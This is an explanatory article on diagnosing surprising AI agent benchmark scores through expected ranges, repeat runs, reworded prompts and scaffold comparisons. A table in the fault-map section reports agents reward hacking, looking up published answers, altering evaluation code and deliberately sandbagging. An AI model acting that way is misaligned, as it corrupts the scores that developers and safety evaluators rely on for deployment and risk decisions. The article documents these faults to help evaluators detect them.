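# How to check a surprising AI agent benchmark score: expected range, repeat runs and reworded prompts

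## What does an agent benchmark score measure, and when is it surprising?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, to complete a task. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks and a way to decide which attempts succeed. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completed. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and the scores affect decisions about funding and deployment.

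Sometimes an agent's benchmark score is far higher or lower than expected. The cause may be the model's ability, but it may also be luck, the wording of the instructions or a mistake in the test. To help tell these causes apart, evaluators can compare the score with what other models' results predict, run the same test again, and reword the prompt. What each check can catch depends on how the score is produced.

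### From one task to a score

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, is a good example because it has few parts. Each task comes from a real problem that developers fixed in one of twelve popular open-source Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes an easy task from sympy, a symbolic mathematics library, where the human fix changed five lines of code.

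The agent receives the project's code as it stood before the fix, the text of the bug report, and an instruction to write a patch (a set of edits) that solves the problem. It does not receive the human fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, it also does not see the tests that will decide the result.

A language model by itself only turns text into text. The scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model, makes it an agent. One widely used scaffold, SWE-agent, supplies a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and a search tool. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of these tools. The model answers with a tool call, such as a request to open a file. The scaffold carries out the call and puts the result into the next message. This repeats for a handful of steps or for thousands.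 The episode ends when the agent decides that it has finished or when it hits a limit on steps, time or cost (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*).

The grader, which is code or a model, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. Here it applies the patch and runs two sets of tests: those that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and those that passed before and should still pass. The attempt succeeds only if both sets pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks something else scores the same as no patch. Other benchmarks compare a short answer with a stored one, or have a second language model judge the work. Many check the state of the environment after the agent finishes and ignore its closing message. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may write that it has booked a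 flight, but the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

The software that sets up each task, runs the agent, records what it does and has the result graded is the harness. Its record of one attempt, with every message, tool call, tool result and the grade, is the transcript. (Usage is loose. Many authors write "harness" for what is here the scaffold.)

One pass of the agent through every task is a run, and the simplest score is the share of tasks passed in one run. Since an agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, that share is only an estimate of something steadier: pass@1, the average probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. If an evaluator makes *n* attempts at each of *T* tasks, and the agent succeeds in *c* of them on a given task, the estimate of pass@1 is the average of *c*/*n* over the tasks. A stricter measure is pass^k, the probability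 that all of *k* attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Kirgis and colleagues estimate it with

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no failure. The two measures can come apart a long way. Anthropic's example is an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt: it gets through three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. Now take an agent that always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half every second time. Its pass@1 is also 75%, but its pass^3 is about 56%. A third measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any one of *k* attempts succeeds, and so it rises with *k* where pass^k falls.

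SWE-bench Verified is now more useful as an example of an agent benchmark than as a test. OpenAI says in *Separating signal from noise* that it has concluded the benchmark no longer gives a meaningful signal about software skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own machines. SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's intended successor, also requires agents to pass new tests and preserve old behaviour.

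### Whose score is it?

An agent benchmark score depends on the scaffold, the settings (how much randomness, how much reasoning), the servers that host the model, the machine that runs the tools, and the grader, as well as the model itself. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifts SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, point out that people read an agent benchmark score in three ways: as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a property of the complete agent. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. They also argue that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. This stronger claim is harder to establish. *The Double Measurement Confound in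 Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment that seems to support it. The experiment ran three models with four scaffolds, and changing only the scaffold shifted one model's average reward by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each combination covered just 15 tasks, so the largest shift amounts to four tasks, and some of that could be luck.

Better evidence for the weaker claim comes from Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, who analysed about 30,000 attempts across 22 benchmarks. They computed a reliability coefficient,

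$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_\delta^2},$$

where the numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between the things one wants to rank, and the denominator adds the variance that can reshuffle the ranking for irrelevant reasons. A value of 1 means a perfectly dependable ranking. For fixed pairs of model and scaffold the coefficient lay between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models alone it ran from 0.148 to 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Longer tests would not cure this: with the same few scaffolds, even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would add at most about 0.10. An evaluator can therefore be quite sure that one *system* beats another and still have little idea which *model* is better.

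Going from a score to a capability is therefore an inference, and it requires some account of what a capability is. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when, roughly, it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They treat the scaffold as part of the background conditions of the test. This fits how engineers talk. Few would say that a model cannot program if it failed because its editing tool crashed, or that it can program if it passed because it found the answer key.

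### What makes a score surprising

A score is surprising when it falls outside the expected range, which is the range someone could have predicted before the run from other models' results and the model's own scores on other benchmarks. If that evidence puts a new model between 55% and 65%, scores of 40% and 80% are both surprising, but 64% is not, even if it is the highest score anyone has recorded.

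The words "could have" are there because usually nobody has written down an expected range beforehand. An evaluator can still work out the range afterwards, as long as the calculation doesn't use the new score. Writing it down first is safer, because almost any score looks reasonable to someone who already knows it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends preregistration, which here means settling the experiments and drafting the report before work on the model begins. It also advises evaluators to start with small runs, to confirm that results are "broadly in the expected range", and to investigate large discrepancies with published scores. Agents are formally outside the document's scope, but it says that many of the practices apply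 to them too.

The top of the expected range can be below 100%. Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. A score of 99% on such a benchmark should worry an evaluator, since an agent has few honest ways to pass a test for something the bug report never mentions.

An expected range identifies scores that need explaining, but a score inside the range can also be wrong. For example, if a grader rejects some correct answers and a leak reveals others to the agent, the two effects on the score may cancel out.

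### Four kinds of explanation

When a model expected to score about 60% scores 80%, there are four kinds of explanation. The model may be better at these tasks than its other results suggested. It may have had a lucky run. The prompt may happen to suit it, and another wording of the same request might have produced 65%. Or something may be wrong with the test or its setup, such as a leaked answer, a lax grader or a tool that should not have been available. The same kinds of explanation apply to a score of 40%: the model may be worse at these tasks than expected, the run may have been unlucky, the wording may not suit the model, or the setup may be faulty, for example because a tool is broken.

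Comparing the score with other models' results shows that there is a discrepancy to explain and roughly how large it is, but not which of the four explanations is right. The comparison is more informative when the evaluator adds a reference run, in which they use their own harness to test a model whose score is already known. If that model also scores 20 points too low, the harness is a more likely cause than the new model.

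Running the test again shows how much the score varies by chance. Part of this variation comes from random sampling of the model's words, which an evaluator can sometimes fix by setting the seed (the number that starts a random generator). If the evaluator cannot set the seed, each new run in effect uses a different one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that some variation remains even at the least random setting, because of how providers batch requests. The run-to-run standard deviation is the typical spread of whole-benchmark scores when the same agent repeats the same tasks. A surprise that is small compared with this spread needs no explanation beyond chance.

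To test whether a score depends on the prompt's wording, the evaluator writes paraphrases that ask for the same thing and give the same information in different words, then checks whether the score changes.

Faults in the grader, tasks or setup are hard to detect because they often persist across repeat runs and reworded prompts. A grader that rejects correct answers over their format will do so in every run, so ten runs will agree closely on a wrong score. If the tests require a file in a particular place but the instruction doesn't name that place, every faithful paraphrase will omit it too. Reference runs catch some setup faults, but to find the others, someone has to read transcripts and inspect the grader. Anthropic says that it does not take scores at face value until someone has done so.

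Because no single check can show that a surprising score reflects real capability, the evidence has to come from ruling out the other explanations and from transcripts that show the agent doing the work the task was meant to require.

### A map of possible faults

Kirgis and colleagues have drawn up the most useful list of what to look for. They read hundreds of transcripts from prominent benchmarks, grouped the oddities that they found, and compared the groups with published reports from testing organisations, among them METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Their scheme follows the chain of inferences that people draw from a score: that it reflects capability (internal validity), that the capability carries over to real use (external validity), and that the agent is safe to deploy. The entries that can push a score up or down are these:

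| Effect on the score | Fault | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inflates | Benchmark lookup | The agent finds published answers instead of working them out |
| Inflates | Reward hacking and shortcuts | The agent satisfies the grader without doing the intended work |
| Inflates | Infrastructure manipulation | The agent alters the evaluation code or exploits a bug in the scoring |
| Deflates | Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose |
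| Deflates | Environmental barriers | Missing tools, failed tool calls or conflicting instructions block the agent |
| Deflates | Grading artifacts | The grader marks correct work as wrong |
| Deflates | Refusals as failures | The model declines the task and the grader records inability |
| Deflates | Scaffold limitations | The scaffold suits the model badly |
| Deflates | Resource constraints | A limit on time, steps or tokens cuts the attempt short |

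Kirgis and colleagues class the last two rows as problems of external validity and the others as problems of internal validity, but they acknowledge that the category depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. A tight token limit undermines internal validity if the benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general skill at cyberattacks. If it is meant to measure a specific model with a specific scaffold and token limit, the limit is part of what is being measured, and the question is whether the result applies to anyone using a higher limit. The rest of their scheme covers what a score leaves out, such as poor code that passes its tests, or a customer-service agent that reaches the right result after a serious mistake.

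The list omits one cause of inflated scores. A weak grader can pass bad work even when the agent does nothing to trick it. Brand and Denain mention patches that pass the supplied tests but introduce bugs the tests don't cover. The list also doesn't include how often each fault occurs across benchmarks, so an evaluator can use it to decide where to look but not to judge which fault is most likely.

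### Why errors in both directions matter

Some of these scores directly inform safety decisions. Wynne and Ududec (2025) write in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that pass rates are the main statistic the UK AI Security Institute reports from its tests of models before release. They warn that software bugs and too little effort to adapt the test to the model can distort these rates. OpenAI adapted SWE-bench for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks from its own models, so the same score can appear in an advertisement and in a risk assessment.

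Whether an inflated or a deflated score does more harm depends on the ability that the benchmark tests. If the ability is useful, an inflated score is worse because it leads someone to hand work to an agent that cannot do it. The US standards agency NIST makes this point about cheating, which makes a score less useful for deciding whether to adopt an agent. A deflated score only leads people to pass over a good tool. If the ability is dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, a deflated score is worse because a developer may release the model without the safeguards that its real abilities require. An inflated score in that case leads to unnecessary restrictions.

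A developer whose model does badly on a coding benchmark has a strong reason to look for a broken grader, but much less reason to look when the score is good. On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is welcome, so it is likely to go unchecked. Setting an expected range in advance, with both a minimum and a maximum, makes it harder to examine only the unwelcome results.

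## What score do other models' results predict?

To claim that a new model should score between 55% and 65% on a benchmark, an evaluator needs other scores. Usually many are available, both from earlier models on the same benchmark and from the new model on other benchmarks. The evaluator can simply look at the previous version's score, which takes a minute and catches gross errors, or use methods as elaborate as a statistical fit to thousands of published scores. Statistical fits take longer and mainly help justify the width of the predicted range.

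### Relatives and peers

The quickest comparison is with the model's predecessor. If the last version scored 52% and the new one scores 23% with the same scaffold, the drop needs explaining. One earlier score sets a rough floor but no ceiling, because it doesn't show how much the developer has improved the model since. Siblings, the larger and smaller models in a developer's current line-up, help to set both limits. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models from three developers on 54 agent benchmarks. After an adjustment for the scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored on average about 4 points above its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 and 18 points above the smallest, Haiku 4.5. An evaluator who knew the Opus and Haiku scores on a benchmark would expect Sonnet's to fall between them, nearer to Opus's.

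A model from another developer can predict a score better than an older model from the same family if it has the same strengths. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tested this in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* with BenchPress, their program for predicting missing benchmark scores. The predictions got worse when they removed a model's closest matches from the data (models whose scores correlated with its own at 0.95 or above). When they instead removed every other model from the same developer, the change was not statistically significant, though it came close on one of their two error measures (p = 0.011 against a threshold of 0.01). Family seems to matter mostly because related models tend to be good at the same things.

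Finding models of similar ability takes some measure of general ability. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number per model. The scale is arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that turns an index value into an expected score. Such a curve has the form

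$$\text{expected score} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-a(C-d)}},$$

where *C* is the model's index value, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty (the index value at which a model should score 50) and *a* is the steepness of the curve. An evaluator can read the expected score off the curve and take the range from how far other models' scores lie from it. The flat ends of the curve are little help, since models of very different ability all score near 0 or near 100 there. And because Epoch AI fits the index to all scores together, the evaluator should leave the suspicious score out before working out the model's value. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It also cautions that a highly specialised model can get a low value despite being strong in its own field.

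A single number per model can't capture every difference between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines these differences using principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first component, general capability, accounted for about half of the variance. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. They did better than their general capability predicted on tasks such as operating a computer, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics.

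An evaluator who uses a capability index to predict a score range should also check how the developer's earlier models scored relative to the index's predictions. If they all scored five points higher than predicted on agent benchmarks, the new model's range should move up too.

### Regression on a related benchmark

Often the most practical method is to find a second benchmark that the new model and several older models have all taken, and to fit a line through the older models' pairs of scores. Percentages are awkward material for this because they run out of room at both ends. A model at 50% can gain ten points. A model at 95% cannot. The logit transform deals with this by stretching the ends of the scale:

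$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{100-s}.$$

The logit of a score is the natural log of its odds, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5. The same multiplication raises a score of 90%, where the odds are 9, only to about 93%. On the logit scale, both improvements equal 0.41. Predictions from a straight line on this scale always convert back to scores between 0 and 100. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 have no finite logit, so the evaluator has to move them slightly inwards first. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores by regression on related benchmarks, the transform reduced the median error modestly, from 4.96 points to 4.69.

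Here is an invented example. Five models have taken benchmark A, a set of questions, and benchmark B, an agent benchmark of 100 tasks.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Score on B according to the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 30.1 |
| 2 | 48 | 37 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 55 | 46 | 44.5 |
| 4 | 63 | 52 | 53.0 |
| 5 | 70 | 61 | 60.9 |

The least-squares line through the transformed scores is

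$$\operatorname{logit}(B) = -0.43 + 1.03\,\operatorname{logit}(A).$$

A sixth model scores 60 on A. The line predicts about 50 on B. For the range, the evaluator needs a prediction interval, which allows both for error in the line and for the scatter of individual models around it:

$$\hat{y} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted logit, *x* is the new model's logit on A, the $x_i$ are the older models' logits on A, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The typical distance of the five points from the line, *s*, is 0.044. For a 95% interval, the multiplier *t* is 3.18 with five models and approaches 1.96 with many. The margin is 0.155 on the logit scale, which gives a score range of roughly 46 to 54.

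The new model scores 31.

That is 19 points below the prediction, but the regression does not show which of the two scores is odd. The same line predicts a score of about 41 on A for a model that scores 31 on B. If the developer had tuned the model to benchmark A, the 60 would be misleading and the 31 would be about right. Scores on a third and fourth benchmark can show which one is odd, and the natural extension is to use every benchmark at once.

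### Filling in a whole table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a table of published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026. Most models have been tested on only a fraction of the benchmarks, so the table's 2,604 scores fill 23.3% of its cells. BenchPress estimates the missing scores.

It can do so because the table has a simple structure, which Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe as "effectively rank-2". A table has rank 1 if every entry is the product of one number for its row and one number for its column. In a rank-2 table, every entry is the sum of two such products:

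$$x_{mb} \approx u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $x_{mb}$ is model *m*'s score on benchmark *b*, after a logit transform and a rescaling that gives every benchmark the same average and spread. The two *u* values describe the model, and the two *v* values describe the benchmark. If the formula had only the first product and all its *v* values were positive, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order. The second product allows one model to beat another at coding but lose to it at mathematics.

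In the fitted table, the first factor tracks general capability, and the second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics. Four of the five models highest on the second factor are Claude models, and the benchmarks at the opposite end include maths contests. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a different set of scores, which makes the borderline second factor somewhat more believable.

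The best evidence for rank 2 comes from predicting hidden scores. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some scores and tried to recover them with different ranks, rank 2 gave the lowest error. On the logit scale, it also did so when they removed the newest 17 models as a group and predicted each one from older models and some of its own scores. They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in every completely filled part of the table they examined. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one of those parts has only four benchmarks and another has only six models, which left little room for a third factor to appear.

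The default version of BenchPress starts from each model's average level and adds the two products as a correction, so it fits three numbers per model in total. It holds the benchmark numbers fixed while it solves for the model numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A small penalty on large numbers keeps it from fitting noise.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared this method with cruder ones by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them. All the results below use the logit transform. Errors are percentages of the true score, so an 8% error on a score of 60 is about five points.

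| Method | Median error | Share of hidden scores it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of other models on the benchmark | 15.6% | 100% |
| The same, adjusted for the model's overall strength | 11.8% | 100% |
| Scores of the most similar models | 9.4% | 100% |
| Regression on related benchmarks | 8.0% | 79% |
| Rank-2 completion of the table (BenchPress) | 7.8% | 100% |

Looking at similar models removes about 40% of the error of a plain average, and using the full table removes only a sixth of what is left. Regression nearly matches BenchPress, but it skips the fifth of cells where too few models have taken both benchmarks, and these are probably harder to predict. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) similarly found that table completion was not significantly better than a simple linear model based on the correlations between benchmarks. An evaluator with no time to build a table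 therefore loses little accuracy by using a few well-chosen related benchmarks.

BenchPress has a median error of 4.6 points, or 4.43 on an August 2026 version of the table with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. Asking a language model to guess also works surprisingly well. Given the scores of five similar models, GPT-5.5 had a median error of 3.5 points when it was also given the real names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 when the names were hidden. The difference must come from what it had learned about those names, possibly including the scores themselves, so the 3.5-point error may not hold for a newly released model.

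### Predicting a model that has just come out

A surprising score usually belongs to a new model, and predicting a new model's scores is harder than predicting scores hidden from a finished table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore tested BenchPress on 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models that were already out, gave it a few of the new model's scores, and used it to predict the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

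These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. The typical model in the group had 34 known scores. If five of those count as perfect, the reported median is about the 41st percentile of the errors on scores that BenchPress had to predict. With ten revealed scores, it is about the 29th percentile, so the fall to 2.57 is partly due to counting more scores as perfect. The fall from 9.2 to 4.83 is harder to explain this way.

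A few results from the new model itself are very useful, and they need not be expensive to get. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for cheap benchmarks that best predict the others and arrived at GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), Aider Polyglot (coding), and MATH-500 and AIME 2026 (mathematics). These five recover the table with a median error of 4.55 points, again counting revealed scores as exact. An evaluator puzzled by one score on an expensive agent benchmark can run them to narrow the expected range.

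### How wide the range should be

To judge whether a score is surprising, an evaluator needs an interval around the predicted score, and the width of that interval depends on the large errors. Using one of these medians as the threshold, such as 4.6 points, would mean investigating half of all scores, because half of all errors exceed the median.

BenchPress gives each prediction its own interval. A small statistical model first estimates the prediction's risk from how much several prediction methods disagree and how much data exists about the model and the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos then divide past errors by their estimated risks and find the multiple that would have covered 90% of them. The interval extends that multiple of the new prediction's estimated risk on each side. The 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 50 has a range of roughly 36 to 64. The 80%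 intervals are about 20 points wide and the 95% intervals about 35. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same median error, the 90% intervals would be only 23 points wide and the 95% intervals 27, so large misses are more common than that curve would suggest.

The median error is 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions that BenchPress rates most reliable. BenchPress predicts best when many models have taken the benchmark, when another benchmark tracks it closely, and when the table includes recent models with a similar profile. It is less accurate for weaker models and for benchmarks where models' scores are widely spread.

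Even a well-calibrated 90% interval excludes about one valid score in ten. Developers now report around 40 benchmark results with a major release, so about four should fall outside their intervals when nothing is wrong. An evaluator who scans a whole release for odd scores therefore needs wider intervals than one who had doubts about a particular score before looking.

### Agent benchmarks

Only 26 of the 133 benchmarks in the BenchPress table test agents or tool use, and the table has one row per model, regardless of scaffold. Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence for agents. They ran each of eight models with both a general scaffold, Terminus-2, and the developer's own, such as Claude Code or Codex. Each of the 16 model-scaffold pairs attempted every task three times. They then hid half of the scores in the table of 16 pairs and 54 benchmarks and predicted them in several ways.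 Using the benchmark's average as the prediction gave a median error of 11.7 points, regression on related benchmarks gave 8.1, and rank-2 completion gave 6.9. A blend of the last two, adapted from BenchPress, gave 6.3.

For a truly new model, 6.3 is probably optimistic, because every model is in the table twice and the method could often estimate a hidden score from the same model's result with the other scaffold. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged such near-duplicates in their own table to prevent this. But Shi and colleagues had only 16 rows to learn from, and a larger table might give better estimates.

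The error also varies widely around the median. It was 0.4 points on HumanEvalFix, a set of small bug-fixing tasks, but 17 on LAB-Bench, which asks about figures from biology papers, 20 on FinanceAgent and 22 on ResearchCodeBench, where agents implement code from research papers. The last two seem to measure something that the other benchmarks do not. Noise is a less obvious explanation for their errors, because a single factor explains most of the differences between agents within each benchmark, so agents that do better on some of its tasks tend to do better on the rest. When the error is this large, the expected range is so wide that few scores can fall outside it, and the evaluator has to rely on other checks.

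In the same data, the best and worst models differed by 45 points on average, and the best and worst scaffolds by 9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters more, but their eight models include some small, cheap ones. The strongest models from the three developers differed by only 11 points, not much more than the scaffolds did. A range for a leading model should therefore come from scores obtained with the same scaffold, where these exist.

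### Why five models are too few

Given these results, the 95% range of 46 to 54 in the invented example looks far too narrow. It is 8 points wide, while BenchPress uses thousands of scores and still has a 95% range about 35 points wide.

The formula is correct, but it estimates normal scatter from five data points that happen to lie within 1.5 points of a line. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite differences of 1 to 3 points between runs of the same model, so a fit this close is partly luck. If model 4 had solved 47 tasks on B instead of 52, the prediction for the new model would fall only from 50 to 48, but the range would be nearly three times as wide, running from 37 to 60.

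Checking the method against the older models does not help much. If the evaluator hides each of the five in turn and predicts its score from the other four, the largest miss is about 2 points, but five successes in five attempts are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. A high correlation between benchmarks does not make the prediction reliable either. In the BenchPress data, scores on GDPval, a test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99. Only five models, all leading ones, had scores on both, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that with so few points almost any two benchmarks will appear correlated.

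The formula also gives little warning when it is used beyond its data. For a model that scores 85 on A, 15 points above the best of the five, it gives a range of 75 to 83 on B. That range is about as narrow as before, but it assumes that the line continues where there are no data.

An experiment by Zeng and Papailiopoulos roughly indicates how much wider the range should be. They gave BenchPress only five models' scores on a benchmark, along with the rest of the table, and the typical 80% interval was 32 points wide. With 20 scores, it shrank to 23 points. A 32-point interval centred on 50 runs from 34 to 66, so the score of 31 is still just outside it. A 95% interval would probably include it.

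Whether 31 is surprising depends on whether scores on A and B are as closely related as the five pairs suggest. The gap is large enough to justify a small investigation, but not nearly large enough to reject the score. Scores from additional older models would help most, provided they come from comparable set-ups.

### When the jump is real

The main objection to this approach is that a new training method can give a model abilities that no earlier model had, and a range built from earlier models would then make a real advance look like an error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos concede that BenchPress is unreliable for a model whose profile has no close match in the table, and they say a method based on scaling trends is better suited to a model stronger than any in the table. BenchPress is therefore less suited to the models whose scores attract attention.

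DeepSeek-R1 partly tests how well the predictions work for models trained with a new method. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. At its release, OpenAI's o1 was almost the only other such model among the 23 older ones in the BenchPress table. With five of its own scores revealed, the median error on DeepSeek-R1 was 7.2 points, against 4.83 for the typical new release. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude reasoning model in the table, had a higher error, at 7.5. For o3-mini, another early reasoning model, the error was 5.9. The new method made the predictions less accurate, but mostly by only a few points.

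This is probably because the improvement was broad. If a model gets better at nearly everything, its scores on a few benchmarks already reflect the jump, so the predictions for its other scores rise too. A range based only on the predecessor would not adjust this way and would flag many of the new scores. The better methods can fail when a model improves sharply at only one kind of task. The Claude models' strength at operating computers is a mild, documented example. Over several versions, they scored higher on several computer-use benchmarks than their general ability predicted, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic intended this.

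How often to expect such jumps depends on why benchmark scores move together, which Epoch AI treats as an open question. If a single underlying ability drives them all, a large deviation on one benchmark should be rare, and a fault in the test is the more likely cause. But the abilities may be separate, with scores rising together only because developers work on all of them at once. In that case, a developer who puts unusual effort into one area will produce real outliers there. Epoch AI sees some evidence for this second explanation in the heavy spending on training data for particular industries.

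There is no good count of how often a score outside the 90% interval turns out to be a real finding rather than a bug. Zeng and Papailiopoulos relate the size of prediction errors to features of models and benchmarks, but they do not trace individual large errors to their causes. BenchPress also predicts scores on a badly built benchmark as accurately as on a good one, so it cannot expose a flaw that affects every model alike.

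A score outside the range is a reason to investigate, starting with a second benchmark, because a real change in ability should appear on more than one. In the invented example, the evaluator could run the new model on another agent benchmark that the five older models have taken. If the new model scores far below the prediction there too, it is probably weak at agent tasks in general, even if it answers questions well. If it scores close to the prediction, the problem is more likely to be in benchmark B or in how the model was run on it.

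## Were the scores being compared produced in the same way?

A score can look surprising simply because the scores beside it came from a different setup. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model together with a table of benchmark results. Anthropic and Meta both listed scores for two older models on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows:

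| Older model | Score in Anthropic's table | Score in Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6 | 46.7 |

If another new model scored 45, it would look like a breakthrough against an expected range based on Anthropic's table, and slightly disappointing against one based on Meta's. Marie (2026), who compared the tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, suspects that they differ in the benchmark's version, the scaffold, the tools, the limits or the scoring. Both models score higher in Meta's table by similar amounts, 23 and 27 points, so the cause is probably something that helps most models rather than a quirk of one.

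Release tables mix setups partly because of company policy. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the company takes rivals' scores from the rivals' own reports unless it notes otherwise, and Meta has a similar rule for coding and agent benchmarks, according to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*. Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a published score if the source is clear and the test was the same. But a new model may get the newest scaffold, the highest reasoning effort and a long search for good settings, while its rivals' scores are older. Two models from the same developer may also be tested with different settings. The table on Meta's *Muse Spark* page compares Muse Spark 1.3 at "max" reasoning effort with its predecessor at "xhigh", so some of the improvement may come from the extra effort. Outsiders could not check this at launch because Meta had yet to release the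 max version, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

### The scaffold and its tools

Changing the scaffold can raise or lower a score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to results cited by Zhang and colleagues. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the largest single influence on an agent's score.

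Most such comparisons rest on one run per combination, so some of the gaps may be luck. To account for this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the scaffold with that of simply repeating the run. They tested seven models with three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the run. On the other 445, where they tested four of the models, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. But OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, and 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks.

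An evaluator therefore can't correct for a scaffold by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. With the scaffold OpenHands, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31. With another scaffold, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead with OpenHands could be chance, but its deficit with PI was 19 tasks.

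It's unclear which models are most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Epoch AI says weaker ones are. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven scaffolds, weaker models' scores varied more between scaffolds under a lenient pass mark, but not when only full marks counted. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product outperformed METR's own scaffolds in measurements of how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete.

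Tools are part of the scaffold, but they need a separate check because scaffolds with similar designs may offer different ones. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a 28-point gap between scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 on general-assistant questions. The lowest-scoring scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools may explain part of the gap. The 28-point figure also excludes attempts spoiled by a software defect. When Starace counted those as failures, the gap shrank to 14 points, so crashed attempts also have to be treated the same way in both scores.

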